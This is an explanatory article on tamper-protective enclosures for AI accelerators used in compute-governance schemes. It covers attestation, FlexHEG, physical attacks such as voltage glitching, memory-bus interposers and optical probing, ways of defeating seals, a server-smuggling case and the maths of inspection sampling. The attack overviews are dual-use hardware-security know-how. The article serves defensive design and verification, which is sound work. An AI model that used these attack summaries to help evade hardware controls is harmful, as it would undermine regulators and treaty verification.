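# Tamper-evident and tamper-responsive enclosures for AI accelerators

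## What a tamper-protective enclosure is and what it protects on a GPU

A tamper-protective enclosure is a physical barrier around electronic hardware that slows intruders, records the intrusion or reacts to it. The best-known ones protect hardware security modules (HSMs), the small computers in which banks store and use cryptographic keys. In the mid-2020s, researchers proposed similar enclosures for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. Most accelerators now in use are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by NVIDIA. An enclosure would let an outsider, such as a regulator or a treaty partner, rely on accelerators held by someone else.

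The main difficulty is that the person holding the hardware may be the attacker. Suppose a regulator wants proof that a company kept a training run below an agreed size. The company owns the building, employs the technicians and can open any machine. Software rules alone give the regulator little assurance because, as Ross Anderson explains in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of *Security Engineering* (2020), an attacker can simply change the software if the computer cannot resist physical tampering.

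Banks faced a milder form of this problem. In early HSMs, the key memory drew its power through switches under the lid, so opening the case erased the keys, and staff reloaded them after each repair. Anderson describes the maintenance engineer as the difficult opponent, because he could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. The bank itself still wanted its keys kept safe, whereas the owner of an accelerator that is subject to a rule may want to defeat the protection, and the maintenance engineer works for that owner. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to get away with it, from overt ones, who break their commitments openly. They expect a company to confine cheating to a few trusted employees for fear of whistleblowers, while a state could have hundreds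 of specialists work on it in secret.

### An accelerator from the inside out

The die at the centre is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. On NVIDIA's chips it also carries several small control processors. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the security design of the H100 GPU, largely by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip. It describes one control processor that checks the firmware at start-up, another that manages the GPU and takes commands from the host computer, and a third, called SEC2, that appears to produce the chip's signed reports about itself.

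Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the die, inside the same package, and hold the model's weights and the data it is working on. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. The package sits on a circuit board with supporting components, some of which affect security. For example, a small memory chip beside the GPU can store the setting that turns the GPU's protected mode on or off.

Boards go into trays, which go into racks. In NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a board carries two Blackwell GPUs, a CPU and two network cards. Each compute tray holds two of these boards, so it has four GPUs, and the full rack has 72. Separate switch trays connect the GPUs to one another.

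The links get slower and easier to reach towards the outside. Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes per second between an H100 and its HBM, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink (the direct connection between GPUs) and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe (the standard connection that leads to the wider network). The HBM wiring lies inside the package, whereas NVLink and PCIe run through boards, connectors and cables that a technician can touch. A separate management network leads to the baseboard management controller, a small computer that monitors the machine and provides another way to change the GPU's configuration.

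If an enclosure surrounds a tray, the tray's walls become the security boundary, the closed surface inside which the hardware counts as physically protected. Every cable and coolant pipe that crosses this boundary is a feed-through. The coolant has to remove as much as 1,200 watts of heat from each B200 GPU.

### What an attacker could want

Four things inside this hardware need protection: secret keys, model weights and user data, the logic that enforces or reports on a rule, and the chip's future use.

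The keys are the smallest of these, and much else depends on them. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into fuses on the die, and according to Gu and colleagues, only SEC2 can read it. Other keys last for a session. The GPU and the driver on the host agree on a master secret and derive from it separate keys for the channels between them, 44 in all on an H100.

Weights and user data are bulkier and more exposed. The GPU needs them in plaintext to compute on them, and an H100 stores them in plaintext in HBM. A thief wants to copy them and has no use for the machine afterward.

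The logic that enforces the rule might be firmware that checks a licence, or a counter that adds up the operations in a training run. An attacker can defeat it without stealing anything, for example by resetting the counter.

The chip's future use differs from the other protected assets because the asset is computing power itself. If a state leaves an agreement and strips the controls from its accelerators, it can keep using them without limits, even if it never learns a key. Stealing weights may take only one compromised device, as Petrie and Aarne point out, while escaping a licensing scheme could mean modifying thousands or millions of accelerators. An enclosure that only makes each opening expensive therefore protects future use better than it protects weights.

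### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing, which the computer industry already sells, partly protects workloads from an untrusted operator. A workload runs inside a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates. The hardware encrypts the workload's memory with keys that the operator's system software never has, detects changes to that memory, and signs a statement of what software it loaded (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). On a GPU server, the environment begins in the CPU and extends to the GPU over an encrypted PCIe link.

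The performance loss is small enough for ordinary use. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured a throughput loss of roughly 1–3% when running well-configured models on B200 GPUs, and 10–13% when training on eight of them. They assumed the security works and measured only its effect on performance.

It is less clear whether the newest GPUs encrypt data in HBM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 leaves HBM and NVLink traffic unprotected and that the Blackwell generation encrypts both, but no cloud provider then offered a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode to test. Asad and Grunseid had Blackwell machines. Their introduction describes data in GPU memory as encrypted, but their list of encrypted boundaries includes PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink, and not HBM. Until NVIDIA or an independent laboratory settles this, it is safer for an enclosure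 designer to assume that someone who reaches the memory wiring can read the weights.

The signed statement, called an attestation, is meant to show a remote verifier that a device is genuine and runs the expected software. Gu and colleagues describe how an H100 produces one. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from its fused secret and cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware. The Device Identity Key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and further certificates link that one to a certificate belonging to NVIDIA. The verifier checks this chain and checks with an NVIDIA service that no certificate in it has been revoked. It then fetches a report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with the fingerprint of a component such as a piece of firmware. If the fingerprints match NVIDIA's reference values, the GPU passes.

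A GPU's attestation report does not cover the whole machine. Intel warns that attesting the GPU alone is not a complete confidential computing solution, because the CPU must also supply evidence. NVIDIA has extended attestation to network cards and its NVLink 6 switches, as its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes.

A valid signature proves only that the signer had the private key, however many components attest. An owner who opens one GPU and extracts its attestation key can write a report that describes approved firmware and sign it on a laptop while the GPU runs something else. The report will pass all the verifier's checks, so its reliability depends on how well the key is physically protected. The fingerprints also don't reveal a probe soldered to the board, because the probe doesn't change any firmware.

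According to Gu and colleagues, the threat model for NVIDIA's confidential computing excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the HBM, because dense packaging makes them difficult and likely to ruin the silicon. That reasoning is fair if the attacker has one GPU and needs it to survive, but an owner with ten thousand could ruin a few hundred while learning how to carry out the attack.

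### Four terms, and one opened tray

Engineers describe physical protection with four terms. The definitions here follow Entrust's *Glossary*, from a manufacturer of HSMs.

- Tamper resistance is construction that makes physical intrusion slow, costly or difficult, for instance by setting the circuits in hard resin.
- Tamper evidence is a lasting sign of intrusion that a later inspection can find, such as a torn label.
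- Tamper detection is the sensing of an intrusion while it happens.
- Tamper response is an automatic action on detection, such as erasing keys.

The company's nShield Connect has all four. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes baffles behind the vents to keep out probes, a holographic seal on the lid, and switches that sense when the lid opens. The unit then stops all cryptographic work, alerts the operator, and finally forces a reset to factory settings.

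Suppose an employer tells a technician to break into a GPU compute tray built along the same lines. He unplugs the tray and slides it out of the rack. The vents have baffles and the lid resists ordinary tools, so he spends an hour cutting. His cut breaks a seal across the seam, and the seal stays broken even if he closes the lid again, which leaves evidence for an inspector who may come next month. Lifting the lid opens a switch connected to a detection circuit, which runs on a battery and so still works with the tray unplugged. The circuit cuts power to the memory that holds the tray's keys, and the keys are gone before he can reach the board. A harsher response would wreck the GPUs as well.

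Without a battery-backed circuit to erase the keys when someone breaks into the enclosure, a technician could take them weeks before an inspector discovered the break-in. A sensor that only raises an alarm would not prevent this, because the alarm would go to the company that ordered the break-in. Current GPUs pose a further problem because NVIDIA's identity key is stored in permanent fuses, so cutting the power does not erase it. The enclosure would have to protect an additional key stored in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power is cut.

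Designers also can't copy a hardware security module (HSM) unchanged. The nShield Connect, an HSM, lets its owner turn tamper detection off from a menu. The unit resets itself, and staff who hold enough administrator cards can then restore the keys. This suits a bank, which wants to resume work after a false alarm. If an accelerator is meant to provide evidence against its owner, letting the owner turn off detection or restore the keys would defeat the purpose.

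### The FlexHEG proposal

Even a perfect enclosure cannot stop an owner from sending the tray a forbidden training run through the network port. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a proposal to address this by pairing the enclosure with a second device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed the proposal from a concept by co-author David Dalrymple.

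The second device is the guarantee processor, a general-purpose processor that sits between the accelerator and the outside world and ideally has an open-source design. It can read the instructions and data that go in and out, check them against agreed rules and sign the result. For example, it might certify that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact number or the model. It can optionally enforce the rules as well. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could block an accelerator whose owner fails to install a firmware update about every three months.

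The secure enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. When it detects tampering, it wipes the secrets inside, including the key that signs the certificates. It can also disable the accelerator permanently, for instance by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses on the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for agreements that check past use, but call for disabling the accelerator where the guarantee concerns future use.

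The enclosure and the guarantee processor each cover a weakness of the other. Without the enclosure, an owner could wire around the processor, feed it false readings or extract its signing key. The danger is greatest when the processor is a retrofit, such as a replacement network card, because an attacker can separate an add-on from the accelerator more easily than a circuit on the same die. The enclosure, in turn, needs feed-throughs for data cables, and an attacker can tap those cables without touching its walls. The processor can make such taps useless by encrypting and authenticating the traffic before it leaves.

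The price of that encryption depends on which links cross the boundary. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a standard method, AES-GCM, takes about 75 operations per byte, and they set this against the 1.98 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations that an H100 can do each second. For all NVLink traffic the share of the chip's capacity is

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%.

The same calculation gives about 0.5% for PCIe and 11% for HBM. These are order-of-magnitude figures, and dedicated encryption circuits might reduce them, but they are a reason to put the memory inside the boundary.

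The two parts are meant to work independently, so that different parties can design and build them. Petrie and colleagues also separate the tamper-response circuit from the guarantee processor, which has a network connection, so that nobody can trigger the response remotely. Otherwise, a rival state that found a flaw in the processor's software might destroy all the accelerators in a data centre. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is technically feasible, though they expect that the first versions may have to rely on locks, seals, simple sensors and security cameras.

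## Physical attacks an enclosure has to stop

An attacker with physical access to an accelerator can attack it from outside the case, or open the case and attack the circuit board, the memory wires, the inside of the chip package or the bare silicon. Each step inward tends to require better equipment and destroy more hardware, but the cost does not rise evenly. In 2025, two research groups extracted secrets from protected servers by tapping the memory wires, each spending no more than $1,000 on the tap.

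### Outside the case

An owner can sometimes extract a key without opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The attacker first runs their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploits flaws in the controller that guards the fuses to read the root seed, the permanent secret behind the key that signs the chip's attestations. The paper demonstrates the attack only on AMD's processors, but NVIDIA's GPUs also keep their identity key in fuses, and no enclosure can protect such a key from faulty firmware.

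Here, an enclosure does have to cover the feed-throughs. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, AMD listed physical threats to systems that use its Versal Premium chips, including tapped PCIe and memory wiring and swapped network, storage or accelerator cards, ServeTheHome reported. Encryption protects data on tapped wiring, but to catch a swapped card, each component has to prove its identity to the others. Smugglers exploit the lack of identity checks more crudely by swapping labels between machines.

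### On the board

An attacker who opens the case can reach the circuits that power the chip. Disturbing the power at the right moment, a method called voltage fault injection, can make a processor skip a check or accept a forbidden command. In 2021, researchers at TU Berlin used this method to extract keys from the security processor in AMD's EPYC chips, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*.

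In November 2026, a researcher known as Kate claimed on her blog that she had used a voltage fault to change locked fuses on NVIDIA's GA100, the die inside the A100 AI accelerator. She worked on the CMP 170HX, NVIDIA's 2021 cryptocurrency-mining card. It has the same die, but NVIDIA disabled most of its memory and many of its computing units at the factory. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reports that she burned further fuses and turned much of that capacity back on. Her main tool was a small microcontroller board, which she says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed.

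Kate tested only part of what an A100 does. An 8-gigabyte card gave access to up to 80 gigabytes of memory, and her unlocked cards had 120 to 126 working computing units, against 108 on a retail A100. In one 16-bit arithmetic benchmark, an unlocked card reached 85.9 trillion operations per second and a retail A100 about 72.5. That benchmark did not use the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI training, so it doesn't show that the card is generally faster than an A100. She did not test memory error correction or the feature that divides one GPU among several users, and NVLink does not yet fully work. She says another researcher found the same flaw independently. NVIDIA has not commented publicly.

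If the claim holds, an NVIDIA restriction on how the owner can use the chip failed, and a governance rule would impose the same kind of restriction. Kate blames a design error. A burned fuse can't be restored, so in a safe design burning more fuses should only add restrictions, but on the GA100 it could remove them. Her result concerns one older die and does not show that the H100 or Blackwell GPUs have the same fault.

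To stop attacks on the power supply, the security boundary has to enclose the GPU, the power circuitry and both faces of the board. It also has to detect an intruder before they reach these parts, because sensors on the chip may react too late. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* describes such a failure in field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer configures after purchase. Researchers lowered the voltage so quickly that the chip's own monitor could not erase the secrets in time. The chip stopped computing but kept its memory contents, so an attacker could take as long as needed to read them.

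### On the memory bus

A server's CPU keeps most of its data in memory modules that plug into sockets on the board. An attacker can fit an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and the memory, and record the traffic. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that the unencrypted memory addresses alone reveal a good deal about what a protected program is doing. Estimates at the time put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues consider that figure vastly too high, because they built their setup for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and hobbyist tools.

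Researchers published three interposer attacks in 2025, the last of which was TEE.fail. The attacks broke Intel's trusted execution environments (SGX and TDX) and AMD's (SEV-SNP).

- WireTap came from Georgia Tech and Purdue University. The researchers read traffic to DDR4 memory, an older type of server memory, and extracted attestation keys from Intel's SGX. SecurityWeek puts the equipment at less than $1,000.
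- Battering RAM came from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Its interposer also works on DDR4 but actively redirects memory accesses, which let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory. KU Leuven gives the cost as under 50 euros and says the attack works on AMD servers too.
- TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers.

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit deterministic memory encryption. If the CPU writes the same data to the same memory address twice, the same encrypted bytes cross the bus both times. An observer can't decrypt them but can match them with encrypted values whose meaning is already known. Earlier versions of SGX, on personal computers, did not have this weakness. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel accepted it to raise the amount of memory SGX could encrypt from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

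Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that both SGX and TDX attestation depend on from a fully updated Intel server. With it, they could sign false attestation reports for software that ran with no protection. They also extracted signing keys from an encrypted virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, even though AMD had added a feature to counter earlier attacks of this type. The Intel attack requires control of the server's operating system, which an attacker who owns the server can easily get.

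The researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. Two applications passed the check while their workloads ran outside any trusted environment. On a confidential computing server, the CPU's attestation is used to verify the software that uses the GPU. Once the researchers could forge that attestation, a true report about a GPU no longer proved that the workload was running on it. An enclosure around the GPU alone would not stop this attack. The boundary would have to include the CPU, its memory modules and the wiring between them, unless the guarantee came from a processor that does not depend on the CPU's attestation. The experiments covered Intel and AMD processors, but not the NVIDIA-designed CPU in a GB200 tray.

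Intel and AMD treat these attacks as outside the threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. Intel states that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or replayed data. It recommends an integrity mode on recent processors against attacks like Battering RAM, but its *TEE.fail* (2025) does not change its general position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigation because such attacks are outside the threat model. AMD does sometimes go further than its threat model requires. For example, its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes for another attack that needs physical access. Memory encryption is harder to fix. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change it on existing CPUs.

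The vendors' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre and fears only its software. Intel tells such customers to consider the physical security of the machines they rely on, and Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only CPUs known to be in secure places. Neither measure helps a regulator if the company under inspection runs the facility. According to KU Leuven, maintenance staff are among those who could carry out Battering RAM, and they could do it without leaving a trace. An inspector could therefore find no sign of a successful attack on the motherboard, and only the enclosure could show that someone had been inside.

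### Inside the package and on the die

An accelerator's HBM has no socket for an interposer, so an attacker has to take the package apart. AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices* describes what this can expose in FPGAs that contain several dies in one package. The designers treated the links between the dies as internal, and someone who disassembles the package and reaches the microscopic contacts can read the chip's configuration unencrypted. AMD does not estimate the cost of the attack. The H100's memory wiring also carries plaintext and has the same weakness in principle. An enclosure would have to block access to the package from above, from the sides and through the board underneath.

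The back of the die is its vulnerable side. Manufacturers mount most high-performance chips face down, which leaves bare silicon facing up, and silicon is transparent to near-infrared light. An attacker who removes the package lid and thins the silicon can watch transistors switch, or trigger faults with a laser, without touching the protective mesh on the chip's front.

AMD published two bulletins on such optical probing in 2026, both about its older 7-series FPGAs. *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus*, published in February, covers an attack that recovers configuration data from encrypted chips. *Leakback CRC*, the paper describing that attack, reports that the researchers reconstructed the complete circuit design but could not retrieve data that changes while the chip runs. *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port*, published in September, covers a second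 way to recover configuration data. This attack needs unrestricted access to the back of the die and the kind of equipment chipmakers use to analyse failures. AMD doesn't give a price for the equipment, but it is far beyond the budget of the hobbyists who could build a memory interposer.

AMD places the attack outside the chips' threat model in both bulletins. In the September bulletin, it also advises customers at higher physical risk to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures, or resin that makes the die harder to reach. The enclosure therefore has to cover the back of the die, which is also where heat leaves a GPU. AMD plans to bond a protective die to the back of some FPGA-based chips, but has announced nothing similar for its server processors.

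### Commercial, criminal and state attackers

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes between commercial actors, well-resourced non-state actors and nation-states. They differ in their goals, their budgets and the losses they can tolerate.

A company that wants to evade a rule has engineers who could repeat any of the board or memory attacks, but it has to hide the work from most of its staff and needs the hardware to keep working afterward. A smuggling ring or criminal group probably holds fewer devices and has less reputation to protect. It would look for something to sell, such as stolen weights or unlocked cards, and cheap interposers make some of those thefts possible. A state can also use failure-analysis laboratories and spend years on an attack, and it may not need to hide the work.

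*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for protection that holds against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Ansari argues for the more modest standard of tamper-evident assurance, modeled on international nuclear inspections, rather than unbreakable hardware. That standard works against attackers who fear discovery, such as most companies. It does much less against a thief who needs to steal a key only once, or a state that no longer cares what inspectors find.

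### The first device and the ten-thousandth

The cost of a first success is a poor guide to the cost of defeating a governance scheme. If F is the cost of learning the attack, including equipment and ruined samples, and c is the cost of repeating it on one more device, then n devices cost about

C(n) = F + n × c.

For a state with ten thousand accelerators, the fixed cost F hardly matters, because even a $10 million research effort adds only $1,000 per device. Deterring such a state depends on whether the per-device cost c exceeds the value of an unrestricted accelerator.

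Kate's result gives a rough idea of c without an enclosure. TechRadar reports that each card took between one and 48 hours and needed physical rework and individual tuning. At that pace, 10,000 cards would take 10,000 to 480,000 hours, or about four to 200 days in a workshop with 100 benches running day and night. A state could do this as an ordinary project, though it would be a serious undertaking for a smuggling ring. A software flaw can lower c much further. Before Kate's work, a community project had already opened up 64 gigabytes on the same 8-gigabyte card using only patched drivers.

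If the enclosures wrecked nine of every ten accelerators an attacker opened, and each accelerator was worth $20,000, roughly what TechRadar gives for an A100, the attacker would destroy $180,000 of hardware on average for each accelerator he freed. A state that opened all 10,000 would be left with about 1,000. Its technicians would improve with practice, so the real losses would be lower, but escaping the rule would still be expensive.

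The same enclosure protects a shared secret badly. If all 10,000 accelerators hold one master key, the attacker needs to succeed only once, at the same expected cost of $180,000. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this problem on Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of $57 million whose computers all share one master key. They extracted a private key from one computer and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. Model weights are also a shared secret, because every accelerator that runs the model needs them.

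Designers can gain a lot by giving each device its own keys and by making each bypass laborious. Ansari describes one proposal to scatter 10,000 small licence-checking blocks across a chip, which would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. An attacker might have to defeat many of them on each chip, though no single protected boundary would surround the blocks.

Separate keys do not fully solve the problem for attestation, because one stolen key can sign reports for any number of machines. The verifier can limit the damage by keeping a register of devices and rejecting any key used to report more work than one accelerator could have done.

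## Seals, surface records and inspection as tamper evidence

Fear of discovery deters an attacker only if an inspector can tell an opened enclosure from an untouched one. The usual means is a seal, which records that somebody got in but, unlike a lock, does not keep people out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses seals on a large scale to check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Its standard passive seal is no larger than a coin. An inspector can close a container or hatch with one and return years later to check whether anyone has opened it.

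### How an inspector seals and checks a tray

Suppose a treaty inspector seals a GPU compute tray before it goes into service. She looks inside first, because a seal preserves whatever state the tray is in, including any probe soldered on at the factory. Then she records a feature of the seal that is hard to reproduce, such as a random pattern of fine scratches on metal, by photographing it at a fixed angle under fixed light. A printed serial number would be a poor choice because anyone with a printer can copy it.

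The seal on a tray has to hold together every part that a person could remove to get in, so even a perfect seal on the lid is no use if the base unscrews.

The photograph of the seal matters as much as the seal itself, because an owner who can reach the inspector's files can fit a new seal and replace the photograph to match. The inspector might also alter the record and accuse the owner of tampering. If both sign a digital copy on the day of sealing and each keeps one, neither can change the record later without the other noticing.

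An inspector either examines the seal in place or takes it away. The IAEA does both. Its inspectors verify some types on site, but they replace metal seals and bring the old ones back to headquarters, where staff check the markings against the originals. Nuclear Engineering International reports that cost led the agency to look for a metal seal replacement that it could check in the field.

The last step is to interpret any mismatch, which can come from an intruder, a careless technician or a badly lit photograph. The owner will rarely suggest that it came from an intruder, so the two sides need to agree in advance on what follows a mismatch, such as a laboratory examination or a joint opening of the tray.

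### Kinds of seal

Adhesive labels are the simplest seals. They stick across the seam between lid and body, and tear or change appearance when someone lifts them. They are cheap and suit a flat metal tray, but they deteriorate with hot air and handling.

A loop seal is a wire, cable or metal ribbon that runs through holes in the lid and body and ends in a small locking piece. An intruder has to get past the loop or the locking piece to raise the lid. The tray's designer has to provide the holes. Each loop protects only the parts it ties together, so a tray with a removable base and several drive bays might need five or six loops.

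Optical fibre makes the loop hard to replace. The cable in the IAEA's COBRA seal contains many light-guiding cores, and closing the seal cuts some of them at random. Light shone through the cable then produces a pattern unique to that seal. The inspector photographs the pattern at installation and at each inspection. The IAEA installs about 2,000 COBRA seals a year, typically alongside metal cap seals, so an intruder has to defeat two different designs.

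Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, call a seal active if it carries current at some point in its use and passive otherwise. An active seal can monitor a cable or fibre continuously and record the time of any break, so the inspector knows which day's camera footage to watch. However, it may need a battery, and an intruder can also attack its circuits.

The IAEA's newest passive seal, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal, relies on a unique design etched into the surface of each seal. It is made of aluminium and polycarbonate. The IAEA adopted it after prototyping and testing, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

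Designers could extend the same idea to the enclosure by covering the walls of a tray with a brittle coating that contains random flecks. An inspector could then photograph the whole surface. An intruder who cut through the middle of a panel, where a label or loop wouldn't reveal the damage, would have to rebuild the pattern across the cut. The coating would be hard to maintain because technicians can scratch it when they slide trays in and out of racks, and each scratch changes the surface. It also can't cover vents, sockets or coolant fittings.

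### How seals fare against practised attackers

Seals have a poor record. In the 1990s, Johnston and Garcia reported in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* that their team at Los Alamos had attacked 94 seal designs and defeated all of them. The designs included 28 adhesive tapes, 36 loops of wire, cable or ribbon, two passive fibre-optic seals, three electronic seals and two secure containers. An attack counted as a defeat only if the seal's own inspection procedure would not detect it, so tearing a seal off did not qualify. The 132 attacks took one practised person an average of 4.3 minutes, ranging from 3 seconds to 125 minutes, and none cost more than $750.

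Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals*, extended the work to 244 designs. The fastest attack on each design took a median of 43 seconds and required a median of $5 in tools. Attacking another seal of the same design cost a median of 9 cents. Each extra dollar in a seal's price added only 0.3 seconds to the attack. The team, by then at Argonne National Laboratory, presented these results again at the security conference ShmooCon (2010). More than half of the 244 designs were in critical use, and 19% had a role in nuclear safeguards.

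The evidence behind these numbers is uneven. Rigorous blind tests with the seals' actual users or inspectors confirmed only 7% of Johnston's 393 attacks, and informal tests confirmed another 7%. For 22%, users agreed that the attack would work after watching a demonstration, and for 30% they agreed after only a briefing. The team relied on its own judgment for the remaining 34%. The attack times also exclude practice, which often took far longer than inventing the attack. Still, the confirmed attacks alone are enough to show that an intact-looking seal doesn't prove there was no tampering.

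Better procedures would stop many of the attacks. According to Johnston, 60% have simple and inexpensive countermeasures, which more often involve changing how people install and inspect the seal than changing the seal itself. Another 27% have countermeasures that are feasible but more difficult or expensive. He wants inspectors to practise on samples of attacked seals and to look for the most likely attacks.

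Johnston also criticises the principle behind conventional seals. A seal has to preserve evidence of a break until the inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide the damage or fit a counterfeit. His team built nearly two dozen prototypes of what he calls "anti-evidence" seals. These store information from the day of installation and erase it at once when they detect tampering, so the intruder would have to recreate the erased information. An enclosure that derives a secret key from its own structure uses the same principle.

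If a seal takes 43 seconds to defeat, a company could defeat a thousand of them with about 12 hours of work. But its staff would also have to pull a thousand trays from the data centre, alter them and put them back without anyone noticing or talking. Petrie and Aarne accept that some Cold War seals are apparently breakable, yet expect that doing this to a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators would be hard to hide. Their view is plausible, but it depends more on the surrounding surveillance than on the seal.

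### The dummy servers of 2025

A recent smuggling case shows how little an ordinary label proves. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025 and passed large numbers of them on to China. To satisfy the manufacturer's compliance team, the defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers were supposed to be.

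The conspirators later prepared some of the same dummies for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Two men unpacked them, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and put them back in the manufacturer's boxes. According to press accounts, the stickers came off the genuine servers, but neither this release nor *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, confirms that.

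One of the two men, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate US export controls (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw's trial has been moved to March 2027 (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). The claims against Liaw and the third defendant, who was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, remain allegations.

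The stickers identified the machines and were not security seals, so the case doesn't show how well a good seal would work. It does show that an inspector who reads a serial number from a sticker has checked only the sticker. The manufacturer's audit in August 2025 was even weaker. According to TechRadar, the indictment alleges that Sun sent the auditor photos and videos of the dummies while the auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment at the buyer's expense.

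An inspector could have exposed the dummies by choosing some at random, switching them on and asking each to sign a fresh random number with a GPU's attestation key, which a replica can't do. She should disconnect the network first, because otherwise the machine being tested could relay an answer from a genuine GPU elsewhere. TEE.fail describes a similar trick, in which one computer's attestation was presented as another's.

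Export controls rely on officials being able to check who is using a chip after its sale and detect whether it was diverted through other countries. Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide no way to do either.

### Cameras and custody records

Cameras make it harder to work covertly on many machines because they can watch an aisle or door that everyone has to use. The IAEA maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities in 2023. Data centres typically have round-the-clock cameras already, as Petrie and Aarne note, so the harder problem is making the footage independent of the owner. In the smuggling case, surveillance footage of the men preparing the dummies gave prosecutors evidence but did not keep the dummies out of the inspection.

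An inspector needs footage that the owner can't edit, from cameras that the owner can't redirect. The IAEA seals its own monitoring equipment for this reason, and a gap in the recording is as suspicious as a broken seal. Footage also helps explain damage. If it shows that a tray with a torn label never left its rack, heat or a cleaner may have caused the damage, whereas the owner would need to explain why such a tray had spent two days in a workshop.

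A custody record lists who held each tray, and when, from the factory to the scrapyard. It covers the times when no seal is in place, such as shipping before the first inspection and later repairs. It should also cover unused seals, because an employee with a box of genuine seals needs little skill to replace a broken one. Johnston and Garcia recommend improving how users buy, store, remove and dispose of seals, as well as how they inspect them. With records of unused seals, inspectors can compare the stock with the repair log. If 55 seals are missing from stock but the log shows 40 opened trays, someone has to account for the other 15.

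Paper records are easy to forge. Prosecutors allege that the Supermicro defendants and the buyer's executives prepared false documents naming the buyer as the end user. A record is more credible if parties with opposing interests each keep part of it, but here the alleged conspirators included people on both sides of the sale. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Supermicro had disciplined employees in sales, technical support and business development, and dismissed some, in connection with its investigation.

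### How many devices to inspect

Checking every enclosure in a large data centre takes a long time, so inspectors would usually examine a random sample. Let f be the fraction of devices that the owner has tampered with, and b the probability that an inspector who examines one of them recognises the tampering. A single random inspection finds a case with probability b × f, and finds nothing with probability 1 − bf. If the inspections are independent, n of them all find nothing with probability (1 − bf)^n. The chance of finding at least one case is therefore about

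P = 1 − (1 − bf)^n.

For 95% confidence, (1 − bf)^n has to fall to 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − bf) ≈ 3 / (bf).

Suppose an owner has 100,000 GPUs, each in its own sealed enclosure, and inspectors recognise half of the tampering they examine, so b = 0.5. If the owner has tampered with 1% of the GPUs, inspectors need to examine about 600 to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one tampered GPU. If the owner has tampered with 0.1%, they need to examine about 6,000. The table also includes a harder case, in which the owner has tampered with only ten GPUs, and a less capable inspector.

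| GPUs tampered with, out of 100,000 | Inspections needed if b = 0.5 | Inspections needed if b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 600 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | about 6,000 | about 30,000 |
| 10 | about 52,000 | 95% is out of reach |

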